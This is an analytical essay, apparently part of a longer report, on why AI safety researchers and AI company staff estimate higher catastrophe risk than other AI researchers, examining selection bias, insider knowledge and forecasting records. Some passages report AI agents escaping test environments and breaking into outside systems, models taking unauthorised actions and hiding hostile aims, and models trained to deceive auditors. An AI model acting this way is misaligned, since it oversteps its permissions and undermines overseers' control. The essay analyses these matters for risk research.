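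A more general reply to worries about selection is that people learn about a danger by studying it. People don't discount a toxicologist's warning about a poison just because toxicologists chose to study poisons. The forecaster who compared AI risk with apologetics concedes a similar point, that defenders of evolution, who were right, also built up large collections of rebuttals to creationists.

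But toxicology differs from AI risk in two ways. First, chemistry students usually enter toxicology without firm beliefs about which substances are deadly, so the choice of career doesn't select for high estimates, whereas people who join AI safety organisations generally already have a view on how likely AI is to cause extinction. Second, toxicologists can find out in the laboratory that a compound is harmless, but no experiment can yet show that the probability of extinction is 2% rather than 40%. Selection therefore biases estimates more in AI risk than in most sciences, and the bias takes longer to correct.

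One could test Sempere's argument by paying ten capable sceptics who put the risk below 1% to spend a year building the best case they could for their view. They would never do this work unpaid. If worried researchers read that case and did not lower their estimates, a shortage of counterarguments would be a poor explanation for the gap.

### AI researchers are selected too

AI researchers are not a neutral baseline, though the comparison so far has treated them as one. AI Impacts suggests that a better baseline is what random people would believe if they became well informed. People who go into AI are more likely than that group to expect the technology to advance quickly. Many must also think that it will do good, or at least that building it is acceptable. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* mentions this kind of career selection as a reason researchers' estimates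 of danger may be too low.

In the same model, if each doubling of the odds a person assigns to catastrophe makes them 10% less likely to become an AI researcher, *k* is −0.15 and selection lowers the field's log-odds by about 0.6. Without that selection, a well-informed group would have a median of about 9%, instead of the field's 5%. That would close about a third of the gap to the summit's 25%, measured in log-odds, without making the summit's estimate any more accurate.

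However, optimism that AI will be beneficial lowers a person's estimate of catastrophic risk, while optimism that it will soon be very powerful may raise it, because dangerous systems would then arrive sooner. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger among people choosing a career in AI.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* recommends looking beyond people who work directly on AGI to AI researchers in general, including academics, as ESPAI does. This reduces selection for enthusiasm about AGI, but everyone in the sample still chose to work on AI.

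### The study nobody has run

The best way to separate selection from knowledge would be to record people's beliefs before they choose a field and then follow them. Nobody seems to have done this. ESPAI doesn't follow individuals, and LEAP's panellists were already experts when they joined.

Such a study could follow students starting doctorates in machine learning and applicants to AI safety fellowships. Researchers would ask all of them the same questions every year, including how likely they think catastrophe is, when they expect powerful AI, and what they have read. After about five years, a minority would be working on catastrophic risk.

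Suppose the results looked like this:

| Group | Median at the start | Median after five years |
|---|---|---|
| People who later joined the risk-focused community | 15% | 25% |
| People who stayed in the broader field | 5% | 7% |

The final gap in log-odds would be 1.49. Of that, 1.21 existed before anyone had joined, so selection would account for about 81% of the gap. The future risk workers raised their estimates by only 0.28 more than the people who stayed in the field, who saw the same progress in AI. If both groups instead started near 5% and then diverged, selection could explain very little.

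If log-odds have a standard deviation of 2, a sample of 100 people who join would be enough to estimate their average starting point to within about 0.4, which is precise enough to tell a gap of 1.2 from no gap. But if only one student in a hundred joins, the researchers would have to enrol 10,000 students to find those 100. This is the reason for including fellowship applicants. Many applicants will already have made up their minds, and some will have been reading about AI risk since school, so it is better to give the first questionnaire as early as possible.

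A change after joining could still reflect either better information or the influence of colleagues. Fellowships with more good applicants than places could choose among the borderline candidates by lottery. If those who got a place became more worried than those who didn't, the programme must have caused the difference. Researchers could then give half of the fellows an equally thorough course from well-prepared sceptics, to find out whether the programme taught them something or merely surrounded them with worried people. They could also keep surveying people who leave the community for other jobs. Someone who learned a fact about AI should still believe it after leaving, while an estimate that came from agreeing with colleagues would probably drift back towards its original level.

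## Testing whether AI company staff know something outsiders do not

Staff at the leading AI companies use new models months before the public does, and they see test results that their employers may never publish. Some of them give estimates of catastrophe close to the risk-focused community's. If what they have seen explains this, giving other AI researchers the same information could narrow the gap. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) calls it reckless to dismiss people who have seen unreleased models, but concedes that nobody can check such vague warnings.

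### What staff have said in public

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that executives who sound measured in the press privately admit they are afraid. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that two research leaders still at Anthropic backed him. Evan Hubinger gave his own estimate, and Samuel Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

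Other figures come from Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, and an AI-written summary on the OECD's incident monitor, *OpenAI Employees Warn of Existential AI Risk and Demand Safety Oversight* (2024).

| Who | Estimate | Event | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic | More than 10% | AI kills all humans within ten years | Post supporting Coxon |
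| Neel Nanda, research scientist at Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Human extinction | Press report |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Interview |
| Elon Musk, founder of xAI | Up to 20% | AI catastrophe | Public remarks |
| Current and former OpenAI staff, 2024 | Up to 70% | Catastrophic or extinction-level harm | Open letters and interviews |

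The people in the table weren't sampled from a list of staff, so it can't show what a typical employee believes. "Up to 70%" is only the highest answer in a group. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collects warnings from nine researchers and executives, so it would have left out a colleague who thought Coxon was wrong. Even one of the nine, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, wrote that he didn't know his probability of literal extinction.

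The two estimates are also for different events. Amodei's phrase could cover disasters that most of humanity survives, while Hubinger's estimate is for everyone's death. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who has himself given 10% to 20%, as saying that anyone who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

### Gladstone AI's private estimates

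Gladstone AI, a small American company, tried to find out what AI company staff would say in private. The US State Department paid it $250,000 for a report on the dangers of advanced AI. The summary of that report, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), describes thirteen months of work and conversations with more than 200 people in government, cloud computing, AI safety and the leading AI companies.

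The report's probabilities come from far fewer people. According to the Business Standard's *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans*, Gladstone asked experts at the companies to privately share their estimates of the chance that an AI incident would lead to "global and irreversible effects" during 2024. Their answers ranged from 4% to 20%. Edouard Harris, the report's lead author, later said that his team had asked only "5-10" people (Krietzberg, 2024, *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*).

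Those are very high numbers for a single year. If the risk stayed the same every year, 4% would compound to 34% over a decade, and 20% to 89%. Hubinger's "more than 10%" covers a whole decade, so Gladstone's respondents probably had a smaller disaster in mind, or hadn't considered what their answers implied over time. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz favours the first reading in *On the Gladstone Report* (2024). He calls the figures "crazy high" as estimates of existential risk, but says he wouldn't bet at 26 to 1 against an incident that killed a thousand people or did $200 billion of damage.

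The year then passed without an irreversible global disaster. This is only weak evidence against the 20% estimate, because a safe year was likely under both estimates. Its probability was 96% under the 4% estimate and 80% under the 20% estimate, a ratio of 1.2.

Harris also said that people working on the most advanced systems gave higher numbers "in every case". Private information would produce this pattern, but the group was tiny. If three of six respondents worked on the most advanced systems, those three would give the three highest numbers by chance one time in 20. People working on these systems might also have sought out that work because they already thought such systems would be powerful.

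### A statement with more than a thousand signatures

The closest thing to a staff survey is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had signed when it was published in July. They warned of "a real risk" that automated AI research would speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing that research. Nolan put the number of signatories at more than 1,300 by September.

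The signatories didn't all work on safety. The Attack Surface, a newsletter about AI risk, lists the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines among them, along with Anthropic's chief executive and co-founders. But the statement contains no probabilities, so someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both honestly sign it. The statement also doesn't show how many employees saw it and declined to sign.

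### Industry and academic researchers

People in companies and universities give similar answers when surveyed with the same questions. In ESPAI 2023, both groups gave a median estimate of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. In Field's survey, industry respondents were, if anything, slightly more likely than academics to think that people overstate the risks.

LEAP's first three rounds give a similar result for AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute made 408 pairwise comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts across 68 questions. Only 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. The questions covered topics such as energy use, employment and mathematics, but not catastrophe.

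"Industry" also covers far more than the companies with the most advanced models. Only 20 of LEAP's 76 industry panellists worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Even if all 20 gave extremely high estimates, the group's median would still fall among the other 56. An engineer who builds recommendation systems for a retailer has no more access to OpenAI's unreleased models than a professor does. These surveys therefore count against the idea that working in industry makes people more worried, but they can't rule out a large difference among staff at a few companies.

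Leaders of those companies do expect faster progress than the panel. In January 2025 Amodei predicted that by 2026 or 2027 AI systems would be better than almost all humans at almost all things. LEAP's average expert expected only 23% of panellists to say in 2030 that the world most resembled the rapid-progress scenario. Chief executives have the best access to internal results but also the most to gain from optimism about their products, so their forecasts can't show whether inside knowledge or self-interest explains the difference.

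### How strong the hidden evidence would have to be

By Bayes' rule, moving from ESPAI's 5% to the summit's 25% requires evidence with a *likelihood ratio* of 6.3, meaning it is 6.3 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't.

To have a likelihood ratio of at least 6.3, even evidence that was certain to appear before a catastrophe must have at most a 16% chance (1/6.3) of appearing if AI was going to turn out fine. Alarming results that most successful AI projects would also run into are therefore too weak to meet this requirement.

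There is also a limit on how likely the hidden evidence is to justify a much higher estimate. If 5% is a fair estimate before anyone looks at that evidence, the chance of finding something that justifies 25% is at most one in five, because otherwise those cases alone would contribute more than 5% to the total risk. If insiders all reached 25% by learning honestly from the evidence, they must have found something that unlikely.

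The table applies the rule to three things an employee might learn. The probabilities are invented.

| What an employee learns | Probability if catastrophe is coming | Probability if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | An estimate of 5% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company has no plan for controlling superintelligent AI | 95% | 70% | 1.4 | 6.7% |
| AI agents have broken out of test environments | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 7.3% |
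| Models keep hiding hostile aims, and every known remedy fails | 60% | 9.5% | 6.3 | 25% |

Several weaker discoveries could together produce a large change. Three with a ratio of 1.85 each would be enough if they were independent, but three reports about the same misbehaving model would not be independent.

An estimate of 10% needs much less support than one of 25%, since moving from 5% to 10% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 2.1. Nolan notes that ESPAI's median for losing control of AI was 10%, close to Hubinger's figure. But ESPAI's question had no deadline and included disempowerment, whereas Hubinger was estimating extinction within ten years. If ESPAI's 5% over a century were spread evenly, the risk would be about 0.5% per decade, and moving from that to 10% would take a ratio of about 22. If AI researchers instead expect nearly all of the danger within ten years, the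 ratio could be close to 2.1.

### What the insiders could have seen

Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low", according to GDN Online, but worried that AI might soon improve itself until it became an existential threat. His explanation doesn't point to a frightening discovery in an unreleased model. The International AI Safety Report for 2026 also concluded that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control, as Axios noted. Insiders and outsiders therefore seem to disagree about systems that nobody has yet observed, rather than about existing ones.

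Gladstone's long contact with company staff didn't produce a decisive result either. Krietzberg reports that Harris and his co-authors found no direct empirical evidence on whether a future AGI would behave dangerously or safely. They relied on theoretical arguments and on experiments with weaker systems, much of which outsiders can read.

Staff are more likely to have an advantage in judging how fast AI will progress. They know which training runs have started and how much of their own research AI already does. Nolan reports that OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one on 28 August 2026, and told journalists about it eleven days later. Such news could reasonably change an outsider's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. LEAP's median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 under rapid progress, about twice the rough overall figure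 of 5%. Learning for certain that progress will be rapid might therefore double an estimate, but it wouldn't multiply it by five.

Many of the insiders' arguments also don't rely on secret evidence. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned of AI agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. An economist or a security engineer could assess whether that is plausible without access to OpenAI's models.

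### Whether outsiders move when the evidence comes out

If private information explains the gap, outsiders should move towards insiders as companies release models and disclose incidents. ChatGPT's release between the 2022 and 2023 ESPAI surveys provided an early test. Respondents in 2023 forecast high-level machine intelligence 13 years earlier than those in 2022, which brought them closer to insiders on timing, but their estimates of extremely bad outcomes didn't rise.

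The disclosures of 2026 were more alarming. OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and OpenAI paused part of its development work. Anthropic's models also took unauthorised actions outside the company during tests. *Fortune* reported in October that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June. Some staff must have known about many of these cases well before the public did.

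It is too early to tell how far outsiders have moved in response. The Forecasting Research Institute finished its LEAP survey on catastrophe on 10 June, just before the US government restricted access to two Anthropic models and before most of the disclosures. That makes it a useful baseline, but the institute hasn't yet published a repeat. The November survey on slowing AI development that Sandle describes can't show a change without earlier answers to the same question. O'Donovan and colleagues could repeat their open-ended question from 2024 about researchers' main worry.

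National security specialists had begun to change their minds even earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, surveyed them before the incidents. In IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, lead author Mariami Tkeshelashvili says that many respondents had revised their predictions in the preceding months and she is sure the incidents would have influenced the results.

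If the private-information explanation is right, news of an incident that staff already knew about should raise outsiders' estimates sharply while barely changing those of staff. A rise in outsiders' estimates alone would not confirm the explanation, because staff estimates might rise just as much. Nolan writes that the incidents also alarmed many researchers inside the companies, which suggests that much of this was news to them.

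Outsiders could also have good reasons not to change their estimates. LEAP's median expert already thought it more likely than not that AI would cause a disaster with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. Someone who expects accidents of that size even if AI eventually turns out well learns little from a break-in that killed nobody, and may be reassured by the companies pausing their work afterwards.

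### Whether people with the same access agree

Safety researchers at AI companies often see the same internal results as the engineers who make the models more capable. If those results explain the high estimates of catastrophe risk, both groups should give similar estimates. If the safety researchers are much more worried, the more likely causes are the kind of people who choose safety work and what they read.

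Coxon is one case that supports the idea that staff have private information, because he trained models and did not work on safety. The broad list of signatories to *Pacing the Frontier* also supports it, but only weakly, because the list does not include probabilities. Yann LeCun is a case against it. He led AI research at Meta for years and had long seen models before the public did, yet he considers an AI catastrophe "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", according to Axios. Meta's models were often behind the best, so his access may have been less informative than Coxon's.

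Coxon's comparison of his two employers is harder to explain by private information. He wrote that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while staff at Anthropic understand the risks well. Both companies build some of the world's most advanced models, so if seeing such models were enough to produce high estimates, their staff should be about equally worried. Differences in hiring and culture would explain the contrast better than differences in access to advanced models, though this is only one person's impression of two workplaces.

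Comparing people's estimates before and after they gain inside access could provide a cleaner test. Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee in September 2026. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. He published this view around the time he joined, so it was probably influenced little by anything he learned on the board. A sharp change in his estimate over the following year would be more informative.

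Government testers would make another good comparison group, because they can see unreleased models but don't own shares in the companies. But their access isn't complete. *Nairobi Law Monthly* repeats a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic withheld its latest model from the UK's AI institute.

### Other reasons why staff might be worried

Companies may hire people who are already worried. Anthropic has long presented itself as the company most concerned with safety, which presumably attracts applicants who share that concern. Hubinger worked at MIRI before he joined Anthropic, so he was part of the risk-focused community before he had access to the company's models. People like him may have already held high estimates when they were hired.

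Hiring could also explain why senior staff are more worried, if Marks is right that they are. In GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*, Jeremie Harris, who co-wrote Gladstone's report, said the companies were increasingly hiring people more interested in advancing AI than in addressing its risks. Suppose a company's first 100 employees put the risk at 20% and the next 900 put it at 5%. The early employees will later fill many of the senior posts, so senior staff will tend to be more worried even if nobody has learned anything from the models.

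Critics argue that AI company staff make frightening claims for commercial reasons, because such claims make the products seem powerful, raise the companies' valuations and invite regulation that would protect the largest firms. Hubinger's post came weeks before a planned share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and some people called his post fear marketing. But he also wrote that the company had no plan for making superintelligent AI safe, which seems unlikely to attract investors. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, wrote that he would give up all his shares for a 1% better chance of survival, but this is weak evidence of sincerity because nobody can yet hold him to it.

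If staff gave high estimates mainly for marketing, their estimates should be lower in private than in public. The little available evidence suggests the opposite. Coxon heard more fear in private, and Axios' reporters found that dozens of insiders had become increasingly worried over several months. However, these accounts come from people who chose to talk. An anonymous survey of a random sample of staff could settle the question, especially if it recorded each person's job, shareholding and access to unreleased models.

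Pressure on worried staff to stay silent would make the public figures too low. The OpenAI group of 2024 asked for better protection for whistleblowers, which suggests its members thought speaking out was risky. At a company where concern is normal, pressure could also make the figures too high. An Anthropic researcher who puts extinction at 0.1% may see little to gain from contradicting the head of alignment science in public.

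Departures also hide some of the concern. If 200 people at a company put the risk at 40% and 800 put it at 5%, the average is 12%. If half of the worried group resigns, the average among those who remain falls to 8.9%, even though nobody has changed their mind. Journalists will hear mostly from the 100 who left.

Insiders can misread what they see. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport recalls a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. An engineer with access to a fast-improving model can learn a great deal about the next model, but much less about whether the one after that will be controllable.

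## Checking each group's forecasts against events

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction in time for the result to be useful, because nobody would survive extinction to do it and a year without extinction is hardly any evidence. If one person puts the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, another puts it at 5%, and both spread the risk evenly over the remaining 74 years, then the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 96% under the first estimate and 99% under the second, a ratio of only 1.03.

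The usual substitute is to score people on questions that resolve within a few years, then check whether the accurate forecasters give high or low estimates of long-run risk. *Improving judgments of existential risk* proposed tournaments that would hold participants accountable for short-term accuracy while they argued about the long term. It is unknown whether skill on short-term questions carries over to long-term ones, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls extending the method to long horizons an open problem.

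### How the XPT's forecasters did

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. Those questions covered subjects including AI benchmarks, bioweapons, nuclear weapons and renewable energy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that experts answering questions in their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

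Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than simply predicting no change or extending the current trend. These two methods had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

AI progress surprised both groups, and the superforecasters more. The table shows the probability that each group had given to what actually happened.

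| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

The four tests aren't independent, because one surprise, how quickly language models improved, probably accounts for most of the result in each. The evidence in the experts' favour is therefore much weaker than the roughly 65 to 1 obtained by multiplying the four ratios, and perhaps not much stronger than the largest single ratio.

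Climate technology went the other way. The median expert expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024 and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Experts were also further out on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. In both fields, then, the experts expected more technological change than the superforecasters did, which helped them on AI and hurt them on climate. (They were different experts, so this isn't one group's habit of mind.)

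The institute also compared each participant's accuracy on near-term questions with their estimates of risk by the end of the century. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This result weakens the case for dismissing the high estimates as the work of poor forecasters, or the low ones as the work of people who don't understand technology. But it isn't strong evidence that forecasting accuracy and risk estimates are unrelated. Many of the 38 questions were about rare events that nearly everyone correctly said wouldn't happen, and such questions can't separate good forecasters from bad ones. Accuracy on hydrogen prices may also have little to do with judgement about AI.

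### Mathematics arrived decades early

AI researchers made the same kind of mistake as the XPT's participants. In ESPAI 2023, Grace and colleagues asked when each of 39 tasks would be feasible, defined as one of the best-resourced laboratories being able to do it within a year if it chose to. According to AI Impacts, respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to write a bestselling work of fiction by about 2030. They did not expect AI to routinely prove theorems publishable in top journals until 2045, or to solve a long-standing open problem until 2050.

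Survey respondents overestimated how long AI would take to solve the open problem by more than twenty years. The full question, which Grace and colleagues give in an appendix, describes handing AI a list of famous unsolved problems and having it solve one "without more input from humans". In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. In October the company posted solutions or progress on 372 problems. Its model had worked through a list of about 4,000, mostly from a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). This is very nearly the procedure in the survey question, and it happened three years after the survey, when respondents had forecast 27.

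The theorem-proving milestone is harder to score, because it requires AI to come up with the theorems as well as the proofs, but OpenAI had supplied the problems. The novel is harder still, because a laboratory might be able to produce one but not try, and sales depend on more than the writing.

After ChatGPT showed that a machine could write fluent prose, researchers seem to have changed their forecasts for fiction but not for mathematics. Among respondents who named years for given probabilities, the typical date for bestselling fiction moved about six years earlier between 2022 and 2023, while the date for publishable theorems hardly moved.

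AI researchers haven't always moved their forecasts in the same direction, though. Grace and colleagues compare the dates researchers gave for 18 tasks in the 2016 survey with those in newer surveys. The dates became later for 15 tasks and earlier for three. Judging by their later forecasts, researchers' 2016 dates for many narrow tasks were too early.

LEAP's experts came closer on mathematics. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Only one of the seven problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000, had been solved by then. In November 2026 a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, was completed with AI. Outside experts also accepted OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined, which is half of another Millennium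 Prize problem, as Dan Kagan-Kans described in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026).

A 60% forecast correctly rated the event as more likely than not, but the event came sooner than the forecast implied. At a constant yearly chance, 60% over 15 years is about 6% a year. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, and 81% is only about 10% a year. Another quarter gave less than 30%, or at most 2.4% a year. Anyone who expected AI to keep improving should have given the first year or two a lower yearly chance than these averages.

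The LEAP panel could provide a test that the XPT couldn't. Many of the people who answered the Millennium Prize question in 2025 presumably also gave estimates in 2026 of the risk of an AI catastrophe, so the Forecasting Research Institute could check whether those who were more accurate on the mathematics question gave higher estimates. It doesn't seem to have published that comparison.

Experts have continued to underestimate AI since then. In its LEAP survey of April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

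### How worried forecasters did

The best test of forecasts by people close to the risk-focused community is a survey about 2025 run by AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the answers of 421 people, most of whom found the survey through the site's newsletter and its posts on X. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from it above 10%, compared with at most 38% of ESPAI's respondents.

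| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software fixes | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
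| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, given how quickly scores rose that year, and overestimated progress on only one of the five benchmarks. Respondents were unusually confident in AI, yet they guessed only about half the actual revenue figure, although the survey had given them an out-of-date starting point. They also expected public concern to grow much more than it did, which may be an easy mistake for people who spend so much time thinking about AI.

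Their record on forecasting danger is mixed. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk from low to medium, and a 65% chance that it would do the same for autonomy. Both happened. They gave only a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high, which it did. One 30% forecast coming true doesn't show poor forecasting, but Epoch AI found that many respondents had doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help with weapons of these kinds, and counts this as a mistake. However, OpenAI's rating is the company's own judgement, and the laboratory trial that Parry and colleagues asked about found that access to AI gave novices no measurable benefit.

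Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were slightly less accurate than those who expected it later, but the difference wasn't significant. As in the XPT, neither side of the long-term argument was clearly more accurate in its short-term forecasts.

A bigger limitation is that nobody gave the same questions to a broad sample of AI researchers, so the survey can't show that worried people forecast AI better than their less worried colleagues. Forecasting one year ahead is also much easier than forecasting 2045. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announces a second round, and sending its questions to ESPAI's mailing list would have been an easy way to get this comparison.

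### Warnings with dates

Most dated predictions from the risk-focused side are for years that haven't arrived. Ajeya Cotra, who placed third among the 421 forecasters, gave 2040 as her median date for transformative AI. In 2021, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, gave 2060, which was no earlier than the date ESPAI's respondents gave in 2022 for high-level machine intelligence. The breakthroughs in mathematics make 2060 look late and 2040 more plausible than before, but neither forecast can be judged right or wrong yet.

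A few forecasts have passed their deadlines. Cal Newport recalls a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that runaway self-improvement was months away, and who was wrong. AI company staff gave Gladstone estimates for 2024, but one year without a catastrophe is little evidence for or against them. Dario Amodei's forecast that AI will be better than almost all humans by 2026 or 2027 has about a year left.

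The median mainstream expert in the 2005 Lugar survey gave a 20% chance to a nuclear attack within ten years and the same chance to a major biological attack. Neither happened. If the two risks were independent, these estimates implied a 64% chance of neither attack, so the outcome is only weak evidence against the experts' forecasts.

Many warnings can't be scored because they don't include a probability. The warning "AI could kill everyone by 2030", for example, could have been reasonable even if everyone is alive in 2031. Critics also tend to remember the confident prediction that failed and forget the cautious ones made in the same year. A fair record requires a list of forecasts compiled before the outcomes were known.

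### Why good forecasts of AI progress are weak evidence about catastrophe

Suppose the risk-focused community does turn out to have been right about the speed of AI. That would bear on only part of its case. An estimate of catastrophe from powerful AI combines two judgements, the chance that such AI arrives and the chance of disaster if it does:

P(catastrophe) = P(powerful AI) × P(disaster, given powerful AI).

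Here are two invented people whose totals match the medians from ESPAI and the summit.

| | Powerful AI by 2100 | Disaster if it arrives | Catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researcher | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Safety researcher | 90% | 28% | 25% |

Now suppose the proofs of 2026 convince both researchers that powerful AI is certain to arrive this century. The AI researcher's estimate doubles to 10%, and the safety researcher's rises to 28%. The gap shrinks from fivefold to 2.8-fold, and they now disagree only about whether people can keep such systems under control. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is hardly evidence about that. Changing her view on speed alone can't take the AI researcher's estimate above 10%.

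LEAP's real figures fit this pattern. The panel's median estimate was 10% if progress is rapid, so a panellist who held that estimate and became certain of rapid progress would still be well below the summit's 25%.

A person who foresaw the progress in AI probably understands it better, which is some reason to trust her more about the danger, but the effect on an outsider's estimate is small. An outsider who accepts that powerful AI is coming and gives equal weight to the 10% and the safety researcher's 28% would estimate 19%. If the researcher's better record doubles the odds that she is also right about the danger, that estimate rises to 22%. Even this increase may be too large, because forecasters' accuracy in the XPT was unrelated to how worried they were.

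The next questions to resolve will mostly test the first step again. One XPT question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. A yes would favour the experts' forecast by nine to one, but a no would favour the superforecasters' forecast by less than 1.1 to one.

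LEAP's question about an AI-driven disaster far smaller than a catastrophe is closer to the second step. But the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters gave it a 70% chance by 2050, close to the experts' 62%, so if it happened, it would not show which group forecasts better. It would be more useful to ask questions on which worried and unworried people disagree, such as whether an AI agent will escape its developer's control and keep running elsewhere for a month, or whether auditors can reliably catch a model trained to deceive them.
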